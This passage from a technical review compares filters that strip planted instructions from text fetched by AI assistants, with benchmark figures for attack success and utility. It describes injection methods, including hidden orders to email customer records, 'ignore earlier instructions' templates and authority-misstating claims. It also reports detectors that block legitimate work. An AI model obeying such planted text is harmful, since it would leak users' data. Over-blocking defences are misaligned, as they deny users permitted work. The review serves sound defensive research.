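Filtering barely changed accuracy on ordinary questions. Llama 3 8B answered 77.8% correctly with no filter, 78.0% with segmentation and 77.8% with extraction, even though the detector, trained on one collection, wrongly flagged 12% of clean documents from another. The deleted sentences rarely contained the answer. Wrong deletions would do more harm to a customer who wants a complete repair procedure, because every step matters.

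### CommandSans: who is the instruction for?

Das and colleagues trained CommandSans to distinguish instructions meant for an AI from instructions meant for people. A classifier that deleted every command would ruin the pump firm's manuals. Deleting only malicious commands would be hard because the same request can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

CommandSans keeps the advice about receipts in the supplier's chunk because it is meant for customers, and deletes the hidden sentence because it is meant for AI assistants. The deletion doesn't depend on whether sending the order record would be harmful, so CommandSans would also delete a harmless request to an AI, such as a note asking assistants to cite the page. The firm loses little by this, because its assistant should take instructions only from the firm and the customer.

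Das and colleagues made the training data by giving GPT-4 texts from two public collections and having it mark every instruction aimed at an AI. They checked 100 texts per run by hand and found errors in fewer than 5% on average. They trained the first version of the filter on 4,000 of these texts, none of them malicious. They trained a second version, CommandSans*, on about 5,400 synthetic tool outputs as well. These contained known attacks, with random characters and tags added to make the filter harder to fool.

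The model labels each token as part of an instruction to an AI or not, and the software deletes the tokens labelled as instructions. It can therefore remove part of a sentence and keep the rest. CommandSans* has 279 million parameters and can only assign labels, so it is harder to hijack than a guardrail model that can write text or carry out instructions.

| Agent's model | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, CommandSans* | Clean utility, no filter | Clean utility, CommandSans* |
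|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

These results are for AgentDojo's "important instructions" attack, in which the planted text is disguised as an urgent message. Das and colleagues conclude that the filter does not significantly impair utility, but the evidence is mixed. Gemini completed five fewer of the 97 tasks with CommandSans* and 11 fewer with the first version, while GPT-4o completed eight more with CommandSans*. A filter has no obvious way to help when there is no attack, so much of this variation is probably chance. Repeated runs would show whether it is.

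Das and colleagues also trained a similar model to label malicious prompts. On GPT-4o, 21.9% of attacks still succeeded with this model, compared with 5.8% with the first version of CommandSans. This supports their distinction but doesn't prove it, because the two models were trained on different texts and the malicious-prompt model's labels covered whole prompts instead of the exact instructions.

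CommandSans does less well on text unlike its training data. On BIPIA, a benchmark with several types of document, the first version cut attack success from 69% to 6% for emails and from 62% to 4% for summaries of news articles. For questions about computer code, it cut attack success only from 36% to 35%. It removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

The extra training for CommandSans* did not help in every test either. Its overall attack success rate on BIPIA was 26.5%, compared with 13.8% for the first version and 57.1% with no filter.

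In another test, Das and colleagues planted instructions in 992 texts and compared each filtered text with the original. CommandSans restored 82% exactly. The rest had either lost some legitimate words or kept part of the instruction, and the exact-match score doesn't distinguish the two. Overall, the filtered texts were still very similar to the originals, so most of the differences were small.

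Contracts may be harder to filter. Pai (2026), in *PARSE*, suspects that CommandSans would wrongly delete legal and financial phrases that use words such as "shall", but has not tested this. The pump firm could check this in an afternoon by running the filter on its warranty terms.

### DataFilter: writing out a clean copy

Wang and colleagues' DataFilter writes a new copy of the fetched text without the planted instruction, rather than marking parts of the text for deletion. Given the supplier's chunk, it should reproduce only the first and third sentences, word for word.

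Wang and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B and a public collection of about 19,000 tasks, each with a document to work on. They turned these into triples (u, x, c), where u is the user's task, x the document as the filter receives it, and c the clean copy it should write. Training minimises

L = −log P(c | u, x)

so the loss is small when the filter assigns a high probability to the correct copy.

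Each document appears in four forms. One is unchanged, so that the filter learns to copy clean text in full. The other three contain an instruction from a different task in the collection, which may be as harmless as a request to list the planets. The first of these adds only the instruction, the second also adds an order to ignore earlier instructions, and the third puts a fake reply before the instruction.

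Two further choices are random for each poisoned document.

| Choice | Options and their shares |
|---|---|
| Where the instruction goes | Start 20%, end 20%, random point between 60% |
| How much of the document remains | All 65%, first two-thirds 10%, first half 10%, none 15% |

The positions vary because a real attacker could put an instruction anywhere in a web page or tool output. Chen and colleagues had already found that detectors trained on one position did much worse on others.

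Training on shortened documents corrects a fault in early versions of DataFilter. After deleting an instruction, those versions sometimes made up a continuation instead of copying the rest of the text, because the base model had learned to complete whatever it was given. The correct copy of a shortened document stops where the document stops, even mid-sentence. This is especially useful in RAG, where chunks often end mid-sentence. If the supplier's chunk broke off just after "the guarantee covers", a filter without this training might invent the rest.

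Early versions also sometimes repeated their output endlessly. Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding a new token to mark the end of the clean copy.

Training ran for only 300 steps on two graphics processors, which at the stated batch size covers about 9,600 examples, an eighth of the roughly 76,000 available.

| Test, with GPT-4o as the backend model | No filter | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, highest attack success rate of four attacks | 42.5% | 1.2% |
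| InjecAgent, highest of two | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| SEP, highest of six | 35.9% | 3.4% |
| AgentDojo, clean utility | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| AlpacaEval2, answers preferred to GPT-4's | 54.0% | 54.1% |

InjecAgent tests agents with poisoned tool outputs, SEP plants questions in ordinary texts, and AlpacaEval2 has a model judge the quality of general answers. In one comparison, attacks against PromptArmor succeeded at most 2.5% of the time on AgentDojo, 11.2% on InjecAgent and 4.0% on SEP. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds about half a second and less than $0.0005 to an AgentDojo task.

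Newer attacks get through more often. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested DataFilter in September 2026 with three attack templates and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked.

| Backend model | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, DataFilter | Utility, no filter | Utility, DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.1% | 32.1% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 99% | 87% |
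| Kimi-K2.6 | 71.4% | 17.9% | 96% | 87% |

The templates were not tuned to defeat DataFilter, so attackers who study the filter would probably do better. *Render Before Reading* also proposes a competing defence, which its tests may favour. Even so, its 9 to 12 point fall in utility is much larger than the two points that Wang and colleagues found. A firm that has not tested its own documents should expect a fall somewhere between the two.

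DataFilter reads the user's task as well as the fetched text. When Wang and colleagues left the task out, the filter stopped every attack on AgentDojo but also deleted many harmless instructions.

### Cost, training and the risk to legitimate words

| Filter | Training data | Work for each text | How it can harm legitimate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | None | Under a millisecond for a short text | Delete useful hidden text or alter unusual characters |
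| PromptArmor | None | A call to a large model | Delete whatever lies between the words it matches |
| Segmentation | About 19,000 documents | A small model labels each sentence | Delete whole sentences |
| CommandSans | 4,000 to 9,400 labelled texts | A small model labels each token | Delete single words and leave fragments |
| DataFilter | About 19,000 tasks, in four forms each | An 8-billion-parameter model rewrites the text | Omit, change or invent words |

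The filters can't be ranked fairly by their published attack success rates, because the attacks and backend models differ between studies. Even with the same model and benchmark, GPT-4o on AgentDojo, and no attack or filter, Das and colleagues measured a utility of 69% and Wang and colleagues measured 81%.

Rules take so little computation that the firm can run them on every page it indexes, and they would have caught the sentence on the supplier's page. They should catch many others too, since most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and Acharya found were hidden from human visitors. The firm needs one of the other filters to catch visible instructions. PromptArmor is the easiest to try, but CommandSans would cost much less for a firm that fetches a lot of text.

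Copying errors, the kind DataFilter can make, are the hardest to notice. A missing sentence may leave a visible gap in the answer, but if the filter copied "two-year guarantee" as "three-year guarantee", the assistant would confidently give the customer the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues measured how well the agent did its tasks but not how accurately the filter copied. The firm could catch such errors with a few lines of code that check whether every word of the copy appears in the original, in the same order. If the check fails, the software can discard the copy and delete the suspect sentences from the original.

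## Can the user's question or the model's attention show what to delete?

Suppose the supplier's page tells customers to email their order number and a photo of the worn seal to its claims desk. That sentence answers a customer who asks how to claim under the guarantee, but it would have the effect of an attack if the customer asked only how long the guarantee lasts and the assistant sent the email anyway. A filter that receives only the page gets the same text in both cases, so it has to make the same decision.

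One way to separate the two cases is to give the filter the customer's question. *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence for agents, does this by giving a language model the user's request along with a tool's output and prompting it to remove instructions and keep only the facts relevant to the request. For the question about how long the guarantee lasts, the model should keep the two-year figure and drop the mention of the claims desk. It would probably also drop the harmless advice about keeping receipts, which the customer might have wanted.

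*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts instructions by whether they fit the task. In the paper's example, a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, which returns advice to simplify long sentences. A detector that flags every instruction would flag this advice too. AlignSentinel therefore uses three classes: text with an instruction that conflicts with the task, text with an instruction that fits it, and text with no instruction. It caught conflicting instructions better than a two-class detector did, probably because conflicting and fitting instructions can have very similar wording. However, AlignSentinel classifies a whole text, so another program would have to find and delete the conflicting instruction.

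AlignSentinel uses attention as its evidence. A language model processes each token using information from the tokens before it, and attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes. The model calculates many sets of these weights, each in a component called a head. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every pair of tokens has 1,024 weights. Jia and colleagues found that the tokens of a conflicting instruction place less attention weight on the user's request than the tokens of harmless text do.

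### PISanitizer: make a model obey, then delete what it obeyed

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to find the exact words to remove. The filter runs on a separate open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has no tools and never answers the customer.

1. The software gives this model the fetched text and tells it to do whatever the text says. The model produces a single token.
2. The software reads the attention weights from that token back to every token of the text, in all heads and layers. It averages the weights within each layer and keeps the highest layer average.
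3. It smooths the resulting scores along the text, finds the peaks, and joins peaks that are fewer than ten tokens apart.
4. It takes the group of tokens containing the highest score and deletes the group if that score is above 0.01.
5. It repeats the process until there is nothing to delete, up to five times.

If aₖˡʰ is the weight on token k from head h in layer l, and each layer has H heads, the score in step 2 is

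sₖ = max over layers l of (1/H) Σₕ aₖˡʰ

Taking the maximum matters because most layers carry little information about which instruction the model is following, so averaging over all of them would dilute the signal. Grouping the peaks also matters, because when Geng and colleagues judged each token separately, they had to choose between deleting useful words and letting more attacks through.

An attacker faces a dilemma here, because a more compelling instruction should attract more attention and so be easier to find.

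PISanitizer targets long inputs, where a planted sentence is a tiny part of the text. It starts deleting without first needing a detector to flag the input. On six sets of long texts, DataSentinel and Attention Tracker, an earlier attention-based detector, flagged every clean text. Prompt-Guard, a classifier from Meta, missed between 50% and 99% of the poisoned texts. DataSentinel also struggled with long documents in LongPIBench.

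The filter also deliberately leaves out the user's question. When Geng and colleagues replaced the order to obey with the user's instruction, the score for answering questions from clean texts fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The model had also attended to the passages that contained the answer, so the filter deleted them. High attention shows that words are driving the output, whether they state a useful fact or carry an attack.

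#### How well it worked

The main tests used 100 tasks from each of the six sets, which cover question answering, summarising, code completion and finding a passage. The texts were thousands of tokens long. The figures below are from tests with Llama 3.1 8B as the backend model.

| Measure | No filter | PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, hand-written attack, by set | 27–97% | 0–1% |
| Attack success, computer-optimised attack, by set | 82–100% | 0–2% |
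| Time per task, clean text | 9.6 s | 10.1 s |
| Time per task, hand-written attack | 10.1 s | 12.0 s |

The filter did not change clean utility on any of the six sets, and it deleted less than one token per clean text on average. In poisoned texts it removed about 90% of the planted tokens, and about 80% of what it deleted was planted. Results were similar with six other backend models. On code completion, for example, the filter reduced the hand-written attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 68% to 0%.

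Geng and colleagues also tried six adaptive attacks, including two optimised by computer to keep the model's attention away from the planted instruction. The most successful attacks worked 4% of the time. They tested each attack on 100 texts, so the true rate could be as high as 10%.

The clean texts were mostly research papers, news, government reports and encyclopedia articles, which contain few instructions. On AgentDojo, where tool outputs often contain legitimate requests, PISanitizer cut GPT-4o's clean utility from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues examined the 13 tasks it had harmed and found that in 11 it had deleted an instruction the task needed, such as a bill's request for payment to a particular account. PISanitizer would probably delete needed instructions from the pump firm's manuals too, because it has no access to the customer's request for a repair procedure.

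### Rennervate: a detector trained on the model's attention

Zhong and colleagues built Rennervate, a filter that reads the backend model's attention while the model does the user's task. The user's question therefore affects what the filter deletes.

1. The backend model starts to answer, with the question and the fetched text in its prompt. The software records the attention from the first 32 tokens of the answer to each token of the text.
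2. A small network combines these weights and scores each token of the text for belonging to a planted instruction. The network has learned which answer tokens and which heads are most informative.
3. The software averages each score with those of its neighbours, over five tokens, and deletes the tokens that still look planted. A run of more than five such tokens raises an alarm.
4. The backend model answers again from the cleaned text.

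*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that methods that read the response can't block it before it begins. If the pump firm's assistant opens its answer with a tool call, the software has to hold that call until step 3 finishes. Reading fewer tokens would shorten the wait but make the detector less accurate. For Dolly, one of five models tested, accuracy was 81% with one answer token, 93% with two and 98% with 16.

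Zhong and colleagues trained the network on 95,000 poisoned texts and 5,000 clean ones. The network has fewer than a million parameters, so the language model does nearly all the computation.

| Test | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, Rennervate |
|---|---|---|
| Texts like the training data, five models | 61–86% | 0–0.2% |
| Other types of task, five models | 7–98% | 0–24% |
| Computer-optimised attacks, LLaMA2 | 83–100% | 0–7% |
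| Adaptive attacks written by a model, five models | 94–100% | 0–19% |
| Adaptive computer-optimised attack, LLaMA2 | 93–99.5% | 0–5% |

In the first of these tests, attacks still succeeded 8–10% of the time when GPT-3.5 was given only the text and told to find and remove the instructions. The 19% in the fourth row is for LLaMA3, the newest of the five models. None of the others exceeded 2% in that test. All five models are small and old, so the trend is worth checking on a current one.

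The false alarm rate was 0.5–2.4% on familiar kinds of text but reached 21.5% for one model on an unfamiliar task. One false alarm came from a harmless text that asked the reader to play a role and listed instructions for it.

To measure how much filtering damaged answers, Zhong and colleagues had a model compare answers based on filtered texts with answers based on the clean originals. If filtering did no harm, the model would prefer the filtered version half the time. It did so in 44–47% of comparisons on familiar texts, but in only 2–17% when the task was correcting grammar. The attacks in the grammar task included some data of their own, and parts of it survived the filter. When the attacks contained only an instruction, the figure rose to 17–35%. Grammar correction is a strict test because one wrongly deleted word spoils the result, but an answer that depends on a part number or a pressure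 limit is just as easily spoiled.

Rennervate responds more to how the model processes a sentence than to the sentence's wording. In one attack that it missed, the model had treated the planted instruction as ordinary text, and the filter marked only two words of it, but the answer was not harmed. Qin and colleagues build on this idea by using the model's attention, before it begins to write, to predict whether it will follow the instruction.

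Attention patterns also change with the setting. Attention Tracker, which applies a fixed threshold to the attention on the user's task, was 83% accurate in tests by Zhong and colleagues. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that it did little better than chance on AgentDojo for most model families, because long, structured tool outputs disrupt the pattern it relies on. Classifiers trained on the attention of individual heads did better, provided the training data came from the same kind of deployment. Rennervate is also a trained detector, but it was not trained on agents' tool outputs, so the pump firm would probably have to retrain it on its own pages and order lookups.

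### SONAR: compare each sentence with the question

SONAR, the filter that *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* proposes, uses the question but not attention. It relies on a model for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The NLI model outputs only those three probabilities, so, like CommandSans, it is hard to hijack. SONAR combines two of them into one score:

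align(u, v) = P(u implies v) − P(u contradicts v)

A standard program first splits the fetched text into sentences S₁, …, Sₙ. If I is the user's instruction, SONAR then calculates for each sentence

aᵢ = align(I, Sᵢ)

cᵢ = P(Sᵢ contradicts I)

qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average for that text. A fact such as the two-year guarantee neither follows from the customer's question nor contradicts it, so a and c are both near zero. An order to drop the question contradicts it and gets a high q.

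SONAR chooses what to delete in three stages:

1. It marks a sentence as a seed if its q is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or if the NLI model considers it at least 50% likely to be a command. If no sentence qualifies, the one with the highest q becomes the seed.
2. It adds neighbouring sentences whose a is at least half a standard deviation below average, and deletes everything from the first to the last.
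3. It compares adjacent sentences with each other, using align in both directions and keeping the higher value. It deletes any sentence with a strong enough link to a seed, either directly or through one other sentence.

SONAR also checks for markers that falsely indicate the task is already complete. If these steps would delete the entire text, it keeps the least suspicious sentence.

In this example, a customer asks whether the worn seal is under warranty. The values of a and c are illustrative, and q follows from them.

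| Sentence on the supplier's page | a | c | q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The seal has a two-year guarantee | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.6 | Kept |
| 2. Customers should keep their receipt | 0.00 | 0.05 | −1.2 | Kept |
| 3. An order to AI assistants to drop the question and email the order record | −0.80 | 0.90 | 3.7 | Deleted in stage 1 |
| 4. The outside address to use | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.4 | Deleted in stage 2 |
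| 5. A claim that sending the record speeds up repairs | 0.05 | 0.03 | −1.4 | Deleted in stage 3 |

Only sentence 3 exceeds the seed threshold of 3.0. The cut-off for its neighbours is an a of −0.38, and sentence 4 is just below that. Sentence 5 doesn't conflict with the question at all. But suppose the link between sentences 3 and 4 scores 0.6 and the link between 4 and 5 scores 0.4. The average is 0.5, which is above an illustrative cut-off of 0.3, so SONAR deletes sentence 5 as well.

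#### Commands and short texts

The example assumes that the NLI model doesn't rate the advice about receipts as a command. If it did, SONAR would delete that sentence and most steps in a manual, whatever the customer had asked. SONAR may not need the rule that deletes commands. Without it, each of the four attacks tested succeeded at most 2.4% of the time, and the score for completing the user's task rose by three to six points. The pump firm should try SONAR with the rule switched off.

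SONAR also deletes at least one sentence from every text that has more than one, even when the text is clean. In a text of three sentences, no score can be more than 1.41 standard deviations above the average, so none can reach the 1.5 threshold, and the fallback in stage 1 often determines what is deleted. The clean texts in SONAR's tests averaged only 2.2 sentences, which may partly explain why changing the threshold made no difference. The SONAR paper cites that result as evidence that the scores separate attacks very clearly.

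Task scores on clean texts still fell by only 2.5 to 5.5 points across five backend models. The loss could be larger in RAG. If the pump firm filtered five chunks separately, it would lose at least five sentences per question, and one of them might be the guarantee. Filtering the chunks as one text would avoid this, but if two seeds were in different chunks, stage 2 would delete everything between them.

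#### How well it worked

SONAR was tested on 208 short texts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general tasks. Four types of attack succeeded 33–98% of the time without a filter, depending on the backend model, and 0–2.4% of the time with SONAR. On BIPIA, SONAR cut attack success to 2% or less for emails, question answering and summaries. For code, it cut the rate only from 83% to 15%, and its creators acknowledge that splitting text into sentences suits code poorly.

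SONAR took an average of 0.04 seconds on clean texts and up to 0.33 seconds on poisoned ones, compared with about five seconds for Llama 3 8B to answer from a clean text. Three adaptive attacks, including one optimised by computer to hide the contradiction with the user's instruction, succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. One of them still lowered the task score to between 67% and 69% by scattering the instruction among other sentences.

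### The same tests for text-only filters

Geng et al. and the SONAR paper each test PromptArmor and DataFilter on the same texts as their own filter. The long-text columns below cover the six sets described above, except that the clean score comes from one of the question-answering sets. The short-text columns are for AlpacaFarm with Llama 3 8B.

| Filter | Long texts: average attack success | Long texts: clean score | Short texts: attack success, by attack | Short texts: clean task score |
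|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0.59 | 66–87% | 96% |
| PromptArmor | 56% | 0.59 | 13–58% | 95% |
| DataFilter | 21% | 0.48 | 2–11% | 95% |
| PISanitizer | 0.3% | 0.59 | – | – |
| SONAR | – | – | 0–1% | 91% |

DataFilter did much worse on long texts than on the shorter ones it was designed for. When the task was to find the right passage among 30, its clean score fell from 1.00 to 0.33. Its disadvantage was smaller on short texts. In a third test, on the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, attacks succeeded about 7% of the time on average against DataFilter and 4% against SONAR, but DataFilter's task score was slightly higher, at 65% compared with 63%.

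PromptArmor did far worse here than in the original paper's tests. Geng and colleagues had to write their own version of it, and SONAR's tests used an 8-billion-parameter guardrail model for it, at least for the timings. The table probably understates how well PromptArmor can do with a strong model and short chunks.

### What a firm needs to run each filter

Most companies that sell online access to a model do not reveal its attention weights. The pump firm can still use attention if it filters with a separate open model.

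| Filter | Uses the question | Uses attention | What the firm has to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISanitizer | No | Yes | An open 8-billion-parameter model |
| Rennervate | Yes | Yes | The backend model itself, or an open substitute |
| SONAR | Yes | No | An NLI model with 184 million parameters |

PISanitizer has the best evidence for using a separate model, since the same small filter protected GPT-5 and other closed models. Zhong and colleagues suggest a similar setup for Rennervate, with ChatGLM-6B running as the substitute on a single consumer graphics card, but they don't give a running time in seconds. However, the results above come from each backend model's own attention. An instruction that has no effect on ChatGLM might still work on the model that answers the customer, so the firm would need to test the two models together.

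### When the attack fits the question

Relevance doesn't show that a sentence is trustworthy. Someone who broke into the supplier's website could change only the email address in the sentence about claims. The altered sentence would fit a customer's question about how to claim just as well as the original, so a filter that keeps relevant instructions would probably keep it.

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences in *PIArena*, including PISanitizer, DataFilter and PromptArmor. They found that many share DataSentinel's weakness when the attacker's goal matches the user's task, because the injection can then be plain disinformation. The bill in the AgentDojo test raises the same difficulty, because its wording doesn't show whether the account belongs to the right person.

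*PISanitizer* suggests using the filter to locate instructions and then having a person confirm sensitive actions such as payments. The pump firm could automate part of that confirmation by comparing the claims address on the page with the one in its own supplier records.

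## Where do instruction-stripping filters fail?

An instruction-stripping filter can delete text that the customer needs, even when there is no attack. It can also leave in harmful text planted by an attacker, who doesn't have to hide an instruction from the filter because some harmful text contains none.

### Legitimate instructions get deleted

Harmless text can look something like an attack. The pump firm's manuals are full of instructions, and its warranty terms say that the customer "shall" return the worn part. A recipe is mostly commands, and a security article might quote a planted instruction to warn people about it.

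In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 60 tasks in which an agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request that the user log in first. They tested GPT-4o with three detectors that check fetched text.

| Detector | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
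| ProtectAI | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard look secure here mainly because they left the agent hardly able to do anything. Prompt Guard 2 let the helpful instructions through, but when it flagged something, it discarded the whole tool output, including the facts the agent needed. A filter that deletes single sentences should lose less, but it still has to separate harmful instructions from helpful ones. Published results for such filters probably understate this problem because they come largely from AgentDojo, where helpful instructions are rare.

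Even on AgentDojo, PISanitizer lowered the share of tasks completed without an attack by 11 percentage points. Geng and colleagues found that under attack, the filter raised the share completed from 40% to 67%. At these rates, the filter would increase the total number of tasks completed only if more than about 29% of them involved an attack. The pump firm might accept the loss, since one leaked order record could harm it more than several unhelpful answers.

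Security articles are especially hard to filter. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector with an F1 score above 0.98. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and 1 is perfect. The same detector flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Moving the alarm threshold didn't solve this. The three detectors Shire and Kim trained themselves flagged at least 23–28% of these prompts, depending on the design. One of them, based on word frequencies, also flagged 25% of harmless legal text.

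The usual remedy is to train the detector on harmless examples that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the examples written for the benchmark, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts to be difficult, so the false-alarm rates on them are not estimates for everyday use. Still, the results suggest that a firm can't fix over-deletion by writing a few hundred harmless examples that resemble attacks and training on them.

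Even a small loss of clean text can matter. A classifier in *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) kept 93.0% of clean text, so a 300-word chunk would lose about 21 words, or roughly one sentence. Models still followed 22% of the planted instructions.

#### Can anything tell a useful instruction from a stray one?

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, put the two side by side. They took 89 tasks for coding agents, removed a necessary detail from each request, and placed it in a file the agent would naturally read. The same file contained an irrelevant instruction. If U is the share of tasks the agent completes after seeing the useful detail, and R the share of irrelevant instructions it declines, the score is

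T = U × R

With no defence, GPT-5.5 had a U of 85% but an R of only 27%, for a T of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a U of 77% and an R of 94%, for a T of 72%. The six defences that Mavali and colleagues tested reduced obedience to the irrelevant instructions, but mostly by suppressing the useful details too. So a model can distinguish useful details from irrelevant instructions, at least when the instructions are harmless and undisguised, and Claude Opus 4.7 did this much better than the defences.

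#### AEGIS: fewer false alarms

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes AEGIS, a detector that is meant to reduce false alarms by using a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes inside each layer. The idea is that when a model is trained to follow instructions, its vectors for instructions form a more compact set than its vectors for ordinary information.

Let μᵢ be the average vector for instructions, μₖ the average for ordinary information, and Σᵢ the covariance of the instruction vectors, which describes how they vary. AEGIS scores each text along the direction

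w ∝ Σᵢ⁻¹(μᵢ − μₖ)

Multiplying by Σᵢ⁻¹ gives less weight to features that vary between instructions, such as the choice of verb, and more to features they share. The program sets its alarm threshold using clean texts and combines the scores from several middle layers.

Combining layers helps because a false signal in one may be absent from the others. Suppose each of three layers wrongly flags 10% of clean texts, and an alarm requires at least two flags. If the layers' errors were independent, the false positive rate would be 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. According to the paper, layers of one model aren't independent, so the benefit is smaller.

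The table compares AEGIS with five of its ten rivals on short texts.

| Detector | Clean texts flagged | Plain attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard | 93% | 0% |
| Known-answer test | 50% | 10% |
| Attention Tracker | 39% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 2.4% | 77% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| AEGIS | 2.9% | 0.1% |

AEGIS's false positive rate is 0.29% in the paper's text but 2.9% in its results table, and only the second figure fits the reported accuracy of 98.5%. Prompt-Guard's false positive rate is 93%, but it raised no false alarms on the long texts that Geng and colleagues used, where it missed most attacks. A published false positive rate is evidently a poor guide to how a detector will behave on someone else's documents.

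AEGIS only partly solves the pump firm's problem. It distinguishes instructions from information but can't tell harmful instructions from useful ones, and its clean test texts were things like film reviews and text messages, so it would probably flag the manual. It also classifies a text as a whole without deleting anything, and it needs access to a model's hidden states.

AlignSentinel wrongly flags less harmless text than DataSentinel because it has a separate class for instructions that fit the user's task. On test data that included such instructions, Jia and colleagues found that AlignSentinel's better version wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless tool outputs and missed about 2% of conflicting instructions. DataSentinel wrongly flagged up to 48% of harmless outputs, depending on the subject. But GPT-4o wrote the test data, and real supplier pages are likely to be messier.

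### Harmful text can sound like ordinary business

Suppose a customer asks how much the firm will refund for a faulty seal. The intruder could add a line to the supplier's page stating as fact that the pump firm's refunds include a repair allowance. The line isn't addressed to an AI, so CommandSans should leave it in. SONAR might also keep it, because *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* assumes that planted sentences are incompatible with the user's request, and this one seems to help answer it.

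In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) therefore define an injection by its source's authority instead of its wording. Text is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. The supplier can say how long its own guarantee lasts, but it can't set the pump firm's refunds. If the supplier's page gives the wrong length for the guarantee, that is misinformation, and detecting it usually takes independent evidence.

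The 90 test cases have an agent do office work, maintain software or settle disputes between buyers and sellers. In one, the buyer submits evidence for a refund of $1,074.99, but the official order record allows $899.99. Each case has one harmful outcome and up to six versions of the planted text meant to bring it about. In the refund case, the text might be a direct demand for the larger sum, a misstatement of the rules, or a false account of what the record means.

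A defence that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate of outright demands to 2.4%. Attacks that misrepresented what a value meant still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and those that misstated the current facts succeeded 12.1% of the time. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the attacks to avoid detection. Restricting the agent's tools helped even less, because the agent was using the right tool but entering the wrong amount. With that restriction, 15.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.0% with no defence.

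The best response is to decide in advance which record to rely on for each question. In the benchmark, users name that record in every request. Real customers won't do this, so the pump firm would have to specify the records in the assistant's standing instructions, and preferably have software check the amount before paying.

*SPILLWAY* applies a narrow version of this idea. One of its rules deletes any claim in fetched data that a payee's bank account has changed, along with the new account. The rule would also delete a genuine notice from a supplier that has changed banks, but the firm ought to confirm such a change by telephone anyway.

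#### PARSE: scoring sentences by profession

PARSE, a filter by Pai, is a response to attacks written in the normal voice of a profession. In a regulatory document, for example, a harmful direction can read like one more compliance requirement. The filter uses ordinary language models with no extra training:

1. One model identifies the document as financial, legal, medical, scientific or DevOps (running software systems).
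2. Another scores how far the whole document directs its reader, from 0 to 1. Documents below 0.5 get a simple paraphrase and skip the remaining steps.
3. For the others, a model scores each sentence for signs of injection, taking the profession into account, and lists the document's facts.
4. An allowlist caps the score at 0.3 for sentences containing standard professional phrases, such as "shall" and "hereby" in legal text.
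5. A model rewrites the document. It neutralises sentences scoring 0.6 or more, lightly edits those from 0.3 to 0.6, and copies the rest.
6. A final check looks for every listed fact in the result, and the rewrite gets one more try if any are missing.

The name PARSE stands for "provenance-aware" sanitisation, but the provenance is a record of each sentence's score and label and of the extracted facts. PARSE doesn't identify who wrote a sentence or whether that person had the authority to decide the matter. The record would still help an engineer see why the filter changed something.

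Pai tested the filter on 122 documents, including company filings, federal rules and medical abstracts, each with one planted attack. Spotlighting marks fetched text as data, and sandwiching repeats the user's instruction after that text.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 of 122 | 112 of 122 |
| Spotlighting | 23 | 113 |
| Sandwiching | 23 | 111 |
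| Paraphrasing everything | 30 | 101 |
| Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier | 23 | 79 |
| PARSE | 19 | 106 |

PARSE stopped more attacks than any other defence, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.014, above the 0.0071 threshold that Pai set because the study made seven comparisons. PARSE stopped four more attacks than spotlighting, which adds almost no overhead, but completed seven fewer tasks.

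Paraphrasing did badly because it discarded details. In one case it reduced a sentence full of sales figures to "substantial revenue growth". It could also turn the two-year guarantee into "a guarantee". PARSE's list of facts is a sensible protection against this.

The allowlist seems to have mattered less than telling the scoring model which profession's text it was reading. It matched only 4.4% of legitimate sentences, and the formal sentences it missed still scored just 0.025 on average. Sentences from the planted attacks averaged 0.41, and only 42% reached the 0.6 needed for full neutralisation.

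Step 2 is harder to justify because it sent 59% of the documents to simple paraphrasing, which showed no clear benefit in the same study. Pai did not keep the individual outcomes, so nobody can check how well paraphrasing worked on those documents. A language model wrote the attacks, and the same model acted as both the agent and the judge. Pai says an informed attacker might exploit the routing in step 2 or the guarantee that listed facts survive, but did not test either.

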